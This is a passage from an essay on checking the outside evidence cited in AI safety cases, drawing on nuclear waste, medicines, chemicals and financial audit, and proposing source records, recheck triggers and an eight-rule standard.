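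In March 2007 the Department of Energy published the results of its own investigation. *DOE Releases Root Cause Analysis Relating to USGS Emails* (2007) states that investigators found no evidence that anyone had falsified information in the way the emails suggested. But some of the infiltration work failed the project's traceability requirements because others could not follow it back to its original sources. ENN's *No Criminal Charges in Yucca E-Mail Controversy* reports that the US attorney had already declined to prosecute.

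So the USGS figures were probably reasonable, but the department could not rely on them in a licence application. The repair was expensive. GAO's *Yucca Mountain Project* (2007) puts the cost of scientific rework over two years at about $16 million, of which Sandia's replacement model took $10.7 million. Checking the original USGS model and its data cost about $420,000, and Idaho's review a further $2.2 million. (These are the agencies' own estimates, which GAO did not verify.)

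The most useful lesson for a reviewer of AI safety cases is to try to confirm a badly documented source's results before throwing it out, for example when an outside laboratory tested a model well but kept poor notes. Starting again protects the reviewer from being accused of trusting bad records. But at Yucca Mountain, starting again without some of the best data seems to have produced a worse central estimate and cost much more. The board also noted that strictly following quality assurance procedures does not guarantee sound science.

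### Medicines: inspecting the laboratory

Makers of generic medicines don't have to repeat the large trials of the original product. They normally run a bioequivalence study, which compares how much of the active ingredient reaches the blood, and how fast, after people take each version. Many companies pay a contract laboratory to run the study, so a regulator may rely on one laboratory's data for hundreds of products.

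The European Medicines Agency (EMA) deals with this partly by inspection. When inspectors find serious problems at a laboratory, the agency can go through these steps:

1. List the medicines whose approval relied on studies from that laboratory.
2. Look for adequate data on each medicine from any other source.
3. Recommend suspending the medicines that have none.
4. Lift a suspension if the company supplies new data showing that its product is equivalent.

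This is the removal test applied to a source.

The agency used the procedure on Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune, India, where inspectors had found irregularities in study data and weaknesses in documentation and computer systems. The review began in July 2023, and *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reports that it covered more than 400 medicines. In December 2023 the agency recommended suspending many of them. Some companies asked for a re-examination, and EMA's *Synapse* (2024) records that the agency's committee confirmed the recommendation on 21 March 2024. One product came off the list of medicines recommended for suspension.

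The agency did not have to show that each study was false or that any medicine was harmful. In an earlier case, inspectors found that samples from different patients were exceptionally similar at another contract laboratory, Panexcell. None of the medicines tested there had adequate data from elsewhere, so the agency recommended suspending all of them. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* adds that the agency had no evidence of harm or lack of effect from any of them. The medicines may well have worked, but their makers no longer had reliable evidence that they were equivalent.

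If a laboratory's computer systems can't show who changed what, an outsider can't tell which of its studies are sound. A manufacturer could reasonably complain that rejecting them all is unfair to the sound ones, but doing so also gives companies a reason to choose their laboratories carefully.

Under EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024), national authorities can postpone suspending a medicine for up to two years in the interest of patients, but companies have to supply the missing data within one year. Letting a medicine stay on sale without adequate evidence seems sensible when patients have no good alternative, and the deadline keeps the arrangement from becoming permanent. An AI developer might ask for the same treatment for a model that many people rely on, but the comparison only works if withdrawing the model would do serious harm and keeping it on the market would not.

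The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had similar trouble with medical devices. In February 2024 it warned manufacturers that it was seeing more unreliable data from outside testing laboratories, including results that were made up or copied from other companies' submissions. It told manufacturers to examine the data themselves before submitting it, and said it could not authorise a device based on data it did not trust. That September it sent warning letters to two testing laboratories in China.

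The FDA made the company that cites the data responsible for checking it, and AI developers should have the same responsibility for data they cite in a safety case. But a careful manufacturer could still miss a copied result because it never sees its competitors' submissions. The FDA can notice the copying because it receives submissions from everyone. Similarly, if an evaluator reused old results or test items for several AI developers, a reviewer who saw only one developer's safety case could find the evaluator's report perfectly convincing.

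### Chemicals: scoring the study report

Chemical regulators often have to sort through a large pile of old studies of very uneven quality. Many use a scale that Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, three scientists at the chemical company BASF, proposed in 1997. An assessor reads the report of each study and gives it one of four scores:

| Score | Meaning | Typical study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable without restriction | Follows an accepted test guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice |
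| 2 | Reliable with restrictions | Departs from the guideline in places, but is well documented and scientifically acceptable |
| 3 | Not reliable | Uses an unsuitable method, or has a serious flaw |
| 4 | Not assignable | Gives too little detail to judge, as in a short abstract or a review of other people's work |

Good Laboratory Practice is a set of rules on study plans, records and archives, backed by inspections. Regulators introduced it after discovering in the 1970s that a large American testing laboratory had faked safety studies.

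The scale scores a study's reliability, and the assessor has to judge its relevance separately. A study can get the top score and still be useless for the question at hand, for example because it tested the wrong kind of exposure. Similarly, a reviewer of an AI safety case who has confirmed that a test was sound still has to judge whether its results transfer to that case.

The scale is quick to use, and it makes assessors give a reason for trusting a study. But it rewards formal compliance. A company that pays for a standard guideline study can get a 1 more easily than a university group with a better experiment and less paperwork, even if the standard test is too crude to detect the effect. The scale also takes no account of who paid for a study or who wrote the report.

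A review of the weedkiller glyphosate shows why authorship matters. In 2000, Williams, Kroes and Munro concluded in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate product, posed no health risk to people under expected conditions of use. Regulators and scientists cited the review for years. In 2017, lawsuits against Monsanto made internal emails public. In one, an employee suggested that company staff had written the review and the named authors had edited and signed it.

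The journal retracted the review in late 2025. Its editor gave several reasons, including the apparent undisclosed role of Monsanto's employees and possible undisclosed payments to the authors. He also objected that the conclusions about cancer rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies were available.

The retraction deprived regulators of an apparently independent opinion. Anyone who had cited Monsanto's studies and then cited the review as outside confirmation had counted one company as two sources. The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The studies behind the review are as good or bad as before, and regulators can look at them directly.

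Klimisch's scale would have helped here if people had applied it strictly. A review contains no new experiment, so it gets a 4, and the assessor has to go to the original studies. But applying the scale would not have revealed who wrote the review. Scientific peer review did not uncover the problem in this case or at Yucca Mountain. The emails came out because of a lawsuit in this case and a licensing ruling in the other.

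### Financial audit: grading evidence by its route

An auditor has to decide whether a company's accounts are materially correct, using evidence that comes largely from the company. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, ranks evidence partly by how it reached the auditor. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through somebody else. Original documents are more reliable than copies. The auditor has to do more work to resolve any conflict between sources.

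A recent amendment covers electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed to its auditor, which is very close to a citation. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Because the company has held this information, it is no longer fully external, so the auditor has to find out where it came from and how the company handled it. The auditor also has to test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that are supposed to prevent or detect changes.

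Auditors also depend on specialists, such as the actuaries who estimate pension costs. AS 1210 covers specialists whom the auditor hires, and an appendix to AS 1105 covers those who work for the company being audited. In both cases the auditor must assess the specialist's knowledge and skill, and any relationship with the company that could affect the specialist's judgement. The auditor must also evaluate the data, assumptions and methods behind the specialist's conclusion. For a company's own specialist, the amount of checking depends on how important the work is to the auditor's conclusion, how likely an error is, how skilled the specialist is, and how much influence the company has over the specialist.

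The international standards, ISA 500 on evidence and ISA 620 on the auditor's own experts, are broadly similar. None of them lets an auditor accept a number just because an expert produced it. The auditor needn't be able to do the expert's job but must know enough to ask whether the assumptions are reasonable and the data are the right ones.

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard shows the risk of relying on evidence that doesn't come directly from its source. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of cash on its balance sheet probably did not exist. According to the *Financial Times*, its auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents from the company and a trustee, and had not asked the bank in Singapore that supposedly held the money. In 2020 the search for the money led to two banks in the Philippines, which both said that Wirecard was not their customer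 and that the documents were false. The company filed for insolvency within days.

EY said, correctly, that it had faced an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors, but asking the right bank directly is one of the few checks that can expose forged documents. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on certain new clients for two years.

If a developer's safety case quotes an outside laboratory, the reviewer can easily do the equivalent check by asking the laboratory for the report. A developer's summary can mislead even without fraud, as Anthropic's account of its staff survey did.

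### What each field checks

| Field | Producer | Process | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste | Researchers' qualifications | Equivalent programme, records | Confirmatory testing | Corroborating data |
| Medicines | Inspection of the laboratory | Study records and computer systems | A new study, if the old one fails | Data from other sources |
| Chemicals (Klimisch scores) | Not scored | Test guideline, laboratory practice, documentation | Not scored | Not scored |
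| Financial audit | Specialist's skill and ties to the company | Data, assumptions and methods | Direct confirmation, recalculation | Conflicts between sources |

The table simplifies a little. For example, a chemical regulator who has scored the studies will usually go on to compare them, but the score covers only the process.

Process checks are the most common, probably because an assessor can do them from documents. They also miss the most, because a laboratory can follow every required format and procedure and still be dishonest or use a poor method. The infiltration figures had the opposite problem, since the science seems to have been better than the records.

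Agreement between sources is the easiest check to overrate. The Department of Energy found plenty of agreement with the USGS's work, but much of it would have appeared even if the USGS had been wrong by a large factor. The glyphosate review agreed with Monsanto's studies because it drew on them.

Repeating the work usually gives the strongest evidence. But as the Sandia model shows, when the second result differs from the first, the reviewer still has to find out why, and the newer result may be the worse one.

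### Checks that an AI reviewer can use now

All four methods in NUREG-1298 would work for AI tests. Suppose the website company relies on an outside laboratory's finding that its model solved only 4 of 100 tasks, but the laboratory kept no record of its software settings. The reviewer could ask two specialists to examine the test and sign a report, look for a second laboratory that had tested the model on different tasks, show that the first laboratory's usual controls were as good as the ones the case requires, or run some of the tasks again.

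Rerunning tests is often much easier in AI than in geology. If the laboratory had misreported 10 of the 100 results, a reviewer who reran 20 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single mismatch may be due to chance. The reviewer would have to run each task several times and look for results that chance can't easily explain.

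A reviewer can repeat a test only with access to the same model. Developers update and retire models, and the public version usually has safeguards that the testers may have switched off. If the developer uses a model only internally, an outsider can't repeat any test without the developer's help. A reviewer should therefore ask early for access to the exact version tested, before the developer retires it.

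Several other checks need only a question or a careful reading:

- From audit, the reviewer can take the habit of getting a report directly from whoever wrote it, and of asking what the developer changed before quoting it.
- From the glyphosate case comes a request for a signed statement of who wrote each important source, who paid for it, and who could edit it before publication.
- Klimisch's category 4 is a useful label for any source that gives too little detail to judge, such as a blog post that reports a score without describing the test. The label means that the reviewer can't tell how good the test was, which is different from calling it bad.
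- Medicines regulators show how to deal with a discredited evaluator: list every premise that relied on its work, then see which of them have other support.

Nuclear-style rules could be too slow for an industry that releases a new model every few months, but AI developers could avoid much of the work by saving records as they test. GAO's 2006 report describes an eight-month effort at Yucca Mountain in which about 150 full-time staff reviewed technical documents, largely to make the science in them traceable, at a cost of roughly $20 million. Much of that money went on repairing old records. AI tests run on computers, which can automatically save the model version, settings and full transcript of every attempt, and keeping those files costs very little compared with reconstructing them later. NUREG-1298 also did not require equal confidence in all data, so a developer could reserve the expensive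 checks for the premises on which the conclusion depends.

### Checks that need legal powers

Other parts of these systems work only because they are backed by legal powers. Medicines inspectors can examine a laboratory's original records, and regulators may reject the laboratory's data if it refuses. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. An AI reviewer normally relies only on a contract, which the developer can end.

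Compulsory disclosure is the hardest power to replace. In the Yucca Mountain and glyphosate cases, the most revealing evidence was in internal emails that the senders never expected outsiders to read. No company is likely to volunteer them, and a reviewer wouldn't know which ones to ask for. A reviewer who can't compel disclosure can judge whether the evidence looks sound, but has little chance of catching a careful deception. Reviewers should state this limit in any published review, since readers may otherwise assume that the review would have caught fraud.

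A contract can partly make up for the lack of an inspection. The reviewer can ask the developer and its evaluators to keep complete records of every test, including abandoned ones, and to let the reviewer choose which records to examine after the tests are over. Because they don't know which records the reviewer will read, they have a reason to keep all of them honestly. This is still weaker than an inspection, because the developer could hide a test by leaving it off the list the reviewer chooses from.

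Pooling evidence from different companies also requires authority over them, or at least their wide cooperation. The FDA can compare submissions from competing manufacturers because they all have to apply to it. AI developers could give one trusted body their evaluators' raw results, but those with unfavorable results would have the least reason to do so.

Finally, regulators control what happens when evidence is inadequate. A generic medicine without adequate data loses its place on the market unless a national authority grants a delay, and a nuclear applicant who can't support its figures doesn't get a licence, so a missing study hurts the manufacturer or applicant. When a reviewer finds that a premise in an AI safety case has no support, the model usually stays in use while the developer decides what to do. Unless the developer has already promised to withdraw the model or add safeguards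 in such cases, it has little reason to decide quickly.

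## Recording sources and rechecking them when they change

A reviewer who checks a source carefully but keeps no notes creates the same problem as the untraceable infiltration work at Yucca Mountain. The next reviewer has to repeat the check, and if the source changes, nobody can tell which conclusions relied on the old version.

### What to write down

A source record covers one link between a claim in the case and an outside source. It should let another person open the same document, find the same passage and see why the first checker accepted it.

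Suppose the website company promises in its safety case that staff will check the status of every cited study once a month. It justifies this by claiming that later papers can't be relied on to mention a retraction. As support, it cites *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2022), which examined how biomedical papers cite retracted work. In the record below, the study's details are real, but the company and the checker are invented.

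| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim, as the case needs it | A later paper that cites a retracted study will usually not mention the retraction |
| Source and version | Hsiao and Schneider, journal article of 4 February 2022; copy saved 1 December 2026 |
| Passage | Abstract: "only 722 (5.4%) citation contexts acknowledged the retraction" |
| Original data | The authors' own analysis of 13,252 citing sentences in open-access articles collected in May 2019; dataset in the Illinois Data Bank |
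| Differences from the claim | The study counts sentences, not papers, and covers biomedicine, not computer security |
| Checker and depth | R. Patel, 1 December 2026; read the abstract and methods, did not recount the data |
| Verdict | Good support in biomedicine; transfer to computer security is plausible but untested |
| What depends on it | The monthly check, and through it sub-claim A, which rests on a published study of past attacks |
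| Check again | If the journal corrects or retracts the article, if a similar study of computer science appears, or on 1 December 2027 |

The row on differences is easy to leave out. An author might mention a retraction once and then cite the same paper in three more sentences without repeating the warning, so the share of papers that mention a retraction could be higher than 5.4%. Without that row, somebody could later write "5.4% of papers", and anyone who copied the number would have no reason to doubt it.

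The saved copy matters because online sources can change. Epoch AI, for example, revised its recorded result for the OSWorld benchmark. A reviewer who finds the new number on the page needs to know whether the developer misquoted the source or correctly quoted an earlier version.

Reviewers should also record the objections they considered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to list 16 things to document about each objection, or "defeater", including the version of the system, the expertise of whoever raised it, the reasons for accepting or dismissing it, and what should prompt another look. The paper recommends keeping rejected objections too. For example, a reviewer might dismiss the worry that the website model could scan a hospital's network because the model has no internet access. If the company later adds a web browser, somebody needs to find that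 objection again, possibly after the reviewer has left.

Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two example systems but have not yet studied whether other people find them useful. At 15 minutes each, full records for a hundred citations would take 25 hours. It makes sense to write full records only for the premises the conclusion depends on, and to record just the source, version, passage and verdict for the rest.

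### Formats that software can read

One reviewer can keep these records in a spreadsheet. A shared machine-readable format would let software find every claim that relies on a source, even across several companies' safety cases. Four existing formats can each hold part of the record.

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an author would cite the study of past attacks as a "solution", the symbol for evidence. According to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), solutions "make no claim" and only name an item of evidence. The diagram would therefore contain a label such as "Study of past attacks", but not the study's finding. The author can fix this by adding a goal that states the finding, so that readers can compare it with sub-claim A.

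GSN also has an "away goal", which refers to a claim argued in another module, a separate part of the overall argument. The author has to repeat the claim word for word and name the module, so a hedged claim can't become a firm one. The author who draws the link also asserts that the two modules' contexts are consistent, which is a claim about transfer. But an away goal can only point to another GSN module, and hardly any research papers are written as GSN modules. The symbol also has no separate place for a version or date.

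The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from the software consortium OMG, lets an author mark a borrowed claim "asCited" and link it to the claim it cites. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) explains that the borrowed claim's truth then depends on the cited claim. It adds that GSN has no equivalent, although an away goal comes close.

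OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* defines other statuses that would help a reviewer. "NeedsSupport" suits a premise whose citation leads to no supporting evidence, and "defeated" suits one that counter-evidence has refuted. "Axiomatic" is riskier because it marks a claim as an agreed fact that needs no further evidence, and an author could easily use it for something like DeepMind's "expert consensus".

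Shotton (2010), in *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology*, took a different approach and labelled the citations themselves. CiTO has 23 labels for the relationship between two documents, such as "usesDataFrom", "obtainsSupportFrom" and "disagreesWith". It also distinguishes a work from its versions, so a preprint and the final article can have separate entries. (The CiTO paper itself gives two publication dates for the version it describes, 19 March 2010 in the abstract and 26 March in the text.)

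With these labels, software could pick out the papers that use a study's data and ignore those that mention it in passing. But a label reflects what the citing author thought the source said. The authors who cited criticism of the Hawthorne effect as support for it would presumably have chosen "obtainsSupportFrom". The labels also link whole documents, so a reader still has to find the relevant claim in the source.

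Micropublications come closest to the full record. *Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2014) proposes a model in which the smallest entry is a statement and the name of whoever made it. A fuller entry also links the statement to other statements that support or challenge it, to data, and to the method that produced the data. These links connect individual claims across papers, so software can follow them back to the original data or find that there are none. Nanopublications, an older and simpler format, hold a formal statement and its origin but not the evidence for it.

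Clark and colleagues applied their model to the part of Greenberg's citation network about the claim that beta amyloid appears in muscle before other damage. The diagram in *Micropublications* traces the claim back to the papers that should contain the supporting data, but the data isn't there. One article in the chain, from *Lancet Neurology*, states the claim as fact and gives no support for it.

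A person still has to decide which sentences make the same claim. The model lets a user group similar statements under one representative, and the notes to the diagram suggest that a single statement could represent every claim in the network. This makes the network easier to draw, but it could hide the transmutation Greenberg found, in which a hedged claim becomes a firm one. A reviewer should compare the original wordings, which stay in the record.

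Tool support is incomplete. According to Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* page, its commercial tool, ASCE, fully supports GSN, including modules. Another tool, gsn2x, supports modules only in part, and its *Standard support* page lists no support for the contracts that connect one module's claims to another's. For SACM, *ACCESS* (2024) reported that no tool could yet produce a complete model-based safety case. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) found that the results of earlier projects to link safety cases to structured data were either obsolete or not publicly available.

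Incentives may be a bigger obstacle than tools. Clark and colleagues noted that an earlier attempt to get scientists to publish machine-readable summaries faltered, partly because authors gained little from the extra work. An AI developer could put its own safety case into one of these formats, but it can't make other researchers do the same for the papers it cites. For now, a reviewer will probably have to enter the sources' claims by hand, and a spreadsheet is enough for that.

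### Following a change forward

Good records let a reviewer work in the opposite direction, from a changed source to everything that relies on it. Suppose the makers of the website company's benchmark announce that their grading software rejected some correct answers. The company's records show that three pieces of evidence use the benchmark: the model's score, the outside laboratory's test, which borrowed some of the tasks, and the forecast. The reviewer can then:

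1. List every claim that depends on those three pieces of evidence, up to the top claim.
2. Mark those claims as in doubt.
3. Compare the change with the exact claim in each record. If the faulty tasks were not among those the laboratory borrowed, its test can stand.
4. Where a claim has lost its support, repeat the removal test on the case as it now is.
5. Decide whether the model stays on the website in the meantime, and record who decided and why.

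The European Medicines Agency did much the same when it listed the medicines that relied on Synapse Labs.

Software can do the first two steps. OntoGSN is a machine-readable version of GSN that Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues demonstrate on a safety case about attacks on language models. A user can search it for all evidence more than 180 days old, or for every claim that a particular defeater affects. If somebody marks an assumption as invalid, the software also marks as invalid everything stated in the context of that assumption. It doesn't automatically spread "valid" marks in the same way, which is sensible because a sound source establishes a claim only if the argument connecting them is also sound.

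Automatic tracing can raise false alarms. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one method in which people have to inspect the results to remove them. Tracing also works only if somebody has recorded the links. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends building an AI safety case directly from a list of hazards and the assumptions behind them, so that when an incident disproves an assumption, the developer can see which parts of the case to revise.

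Several events should prompt a recheck:

- A journal corrects or retracts a source, or its authors post a new version.
- A new study contradicts the source.
- The developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.
- A forecast reaches the expiry date calculated from its margin.
- Something goes wrong in use, or nearly does.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats data from vehicles on the road as the main reason to revise a safety argument. It also lists new laws, standards and best practices as reasons.

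A model change can be hard to notice. Lee and colleagues point out that many companies build products on someone else's model, which the supplier may update without telling them. A company's evidence would then describe a model it no longer uses. The company could ask the supplier for a fixed version, or run the same small set of tasks every day and investigate if the results change.

### How often retracted papers stay in use

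A developer can't rely on later papers to mention that a source has been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider took 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and searched open-access articles for sentences that cited them after the year of retraction. About 95% of those sentences did not acknowledge the retraction. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed also found that fewer than one citation in ten acknowledged it.

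Famous cases are different. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined citations of a fraudulent paper that linked vaccination to autism. The journal retracted the paper in full in 2010, and 71.7% of the works that cited it from 2011 to 2018 documented the retraction. Few sources in an AI safety case will be that notorious.

Citation counts are not a good warning either. According to *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, about 30% of the retracted articles that had any citations were cited more after retraction than before. Journals may have retracted some of these articles soon after publication, before many people had cited them. But Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of suspect clinical trials that found little evidence that a retraction or a published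 warning affected how often people cited a paper. The notices in that study took five years on average to appear, and the glyphosate review stood for about 25 years.

Retracted AI papers have been studied less. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports that 51.1% of them had above-average citation rates for their field, and takes this as a sign of continuing influence. The figure doesn't show this, because it doesn't separate citations made before a retraction from those made after it.

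*An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers had a clear label on at least one public version. A reviewer who opens a copy on an author's website could easily miss the retraction, so it is safer to check the publisher's page and a database of retractions as well. Neither is likely to help with a benchmark. For example, OpenAI's withdrawal of its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro did not involve a journal retraction.

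Retracted results can also reach a safety case indirectly. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study in which researchers followed 35 papers that had described one retracted paper's methods or results. Another 161 citations pointed to those 35 papers, and 23 of those citations relied on the retracted information without citing the original. A developer that checked only its own reference list for retractions would miss this indirect reliance, which is another reason to record the original data as well as the cited document.

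Medical research gives some idea of how much damage retracted sources can do. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* summarises their finding that 1,330 retracted trials were included in 4,095 meta-analyses. The retracted trials changed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of these meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%, and the distorted meta-analyses were used in 157 clinical guideline documents. The same summary reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

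Most of the pooled results held up, but a substantial minority did not, and very few authors checked whether theirs did. A safety case with several good sources for a premise may also hold up after losing one, but the developer has to check whether the remaining sources still support the premise.

According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *RetractoBot* page, researchers normally have no way to learn that a paper they cited has since been retracted, unless they happen to see the notice. RetractoBot emails them automatically. *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, describes a randomised trial of whether these emails reduce later citations. The service is for people who publish research papers, so an AI developer would probably need its own alerts.

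### Safety cases that update themselves

Lee and colleagues propose automating much more than alerts. In their system, a "builder" updates the safety case after every round of design or testing, a "validator" helps regulators or accredited outsiders check it, and a "registry" stores the approved versions.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* replaces human approval with an automatic rule that blocks a release if a required result is missing or too low. Each piece of evidence has six fields: the property, a description, the measure, the result, the evidence and the context. In one example, an image classifier scores 0.85 for accuracy under a particular kind of attack. The evidence field includes a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anybody alters the file, so nobody can reuse the result for a new version of the model unnoticed.

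The hash is an improvement on a document that refers only to "the model". But a safety case like this could stay formally up to date while nobody asks whether its argument still makes sense. For instance, one of Zhao's own examples defines a question-answering system as "truthful" if its data are certified as accurate and it reliably retrieves the right documents. A system could pass both checks and still misreport what the documents say.

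In another example, two image classifiers vote on the answer. Their accuracy under attack is 0.8 and 0.6, and Zhao suggests that a conservative rule might give the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both classifiers are, its accuracy could be as low as 0.4, because the 20% of images that fool one may not overlap with the 40% that fool the other. Once the software uses such a rule, every update repeats the mistake and puts a new date on the result.

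Software also reacts only to changes that somebody anticipated. Gohar and colleagues criticize existing continuous assurance systems for needing predefined triggers and not handling changes of context. Suppose attackers stop using exploit code and start using the website model to write convincing emails that trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords. The study of past attacks would still be accurate, the benchmark score would be the same and no journal would have retracted anything, so every record would look current even though the top claim could be false.

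Supporters of automation can reply that people don't do this rethinking anyway, and a neglected safety case is indeed no better than one updated without thought. That is a reason to automate the search for problems, but not to let software decide that a problem has gone away. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues argue that keeping a safety case current by hand takes so much effort that developers either give up on safety cases or maintain them badly, which creates false confidence. Zhao adds that a certification process lasting years can't work for a company that releases new models every week.

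*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests a compromise in which software renews the evidence for low-impact claims and people review the high-stakes ones. That would save a lot of work, but a claim's importance can change. For example, if the website company's filter fails, the conclusion will depend on the benchmark score, which software may have renewed for months without anyone reading it. The developer should therefore repeat the removal test and sort the claims again whenever a safeguard changes.

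For premises that the safety case depends on, software should be able to flag a claim as doubtful, but only a named person should be able to clear the flag, with a written reason. Bulk updates need particular care. For example, one query listed for OntoGSN would let an auditor take a valid benchmark dataset and mark everything connected to it as valid too.

A human signature can become just as automatic. If the log contains 200 rechecks in a year, each taking under a minute and none changing anything, the reviewers are probably just clicking through. Someone who did not write the case should sometimes list its premises from scratch before opening the records. In the website example, that person might well ask about the emails to hospital staff, because they would not yet have seen a list of records that all looked current.

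## A standard for tracing premises, applied to an example

AI developers already work under some rules on evidence, but these apply mostly to tests of the developer's own model and much less to the papers, forecasts and expert opinions that a safety case cites.

### What the European code asks for

The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission says this chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, such as ordering the recall of a model, would start on 2 August 2026.

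Before releasing a model, a signatory normally has to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case. In it, the signatory explains why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation.

The code sets very different standards for different kinds of evidence. Companies have to test their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that the results are accurate in the test setting, are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere, and are ones other researchers could reproduce. For each relevant test, companies also have to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

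Published studies, past incidents and expert interviews count as "model-independent information". The company must look for it as widely and deeply as the risk warrants, but the code sets no comparable standard of rigour for it. In the website example, the company would have to run its exploit-code tests rigorously but would only have to collect the study of past attacks. Its staff would have no explicit duty to check that the study contains the claim they cite it for.

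The code is stricter about some forecasts. A company that estimates when its models will reach a higher tier of risk must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Its safety margin must also allow for possible errors in its assessments, for example by considering how accurate similar past assessments were.

A company can also rely on the conclusion of an earlier assessment. If a new model is no riskier than an older one the company has already judged acceptable, it can skip some of the work, including outside testing. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements. A model could therefore stay on the market for months after an important premise has failed, unless another part of the code required action sooner.

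### What developers have promised

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in rare cases. Otherwise, the company has said it will "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside review, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its results and its reasons for each major release. But Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, notes that the company may redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property.

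In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but they have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish.

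The auditors will not have an established method to follow either. In its announcement *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside AI companies should see or how they should report their findings.

### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

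| Level | Typical length | What auditors could catch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless practices, selective reporting of results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

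At the first level, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them. At the second, they read the company's safety cases, verify most or all of the contents and rerun a sample of the company's tests. The proposal recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes the third level as very difficult and the fourth as infeasible with the methods available in January 2026.

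These audits would mainly verify what a company says about itself, such as the results it reports from its own tests. They might not catch a company that reported a test accurately but misread the published paper it used to interpret the score. An auditor would need separate instructions to check how the company used the paper.

Samadi proposes scoring public safety documents in eight categories, such as how clearly the company describes the threat and what it would do if the model crossed a threshold. The auditor separately reports confidence in the evidence, because a company can write a clear document about tests that nobody else can inspect.

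### Eight rules for outside evidence

The following standard is a synthesis. People already use some version of each rule, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Write each premise as the argument needs it, and find the ones that the conclusion depends on. Safety engineers do this when they look for the smallest sets of failures that would defeat a system.
2. Check a premise more deeply if an error could do more harm or if the conclusion depends on it. Carmakers grade hazards by the harm they could do, and the nuclear waste procedure took account of how important the data were.
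3. Get each important source from whoever produced it, as financial auditors do when they write directly to a bank.
4. Count separate sets of original data, not documents. Greenberg's work on citations shows how hundreds of papers can rest on a handful of experiments.
5. Give every checked premise a verdict, and keep this separate from any opinion on whether the system is safe. METR did so when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate.
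6. State who saw any confidential evidence and what readers have to take on trust. The STREAM reporting standard for biological and chemical tests has a similar rule.
7. Let the company correct factual errors in a draft, and record its objections. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with controls to stop the company from influencing the conclusions.
8. Give each verdict an expiry date and apply any change in a source to every premise that relies on it. European medicines regulators did the second part when they listed every product that Synapse Labs had tested.

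The reviewer enters the results in the source record, so that the next reviewer can start from them.

### How deeply to check

A reviewer can check a source in four ways, from the quickest to the slowest:

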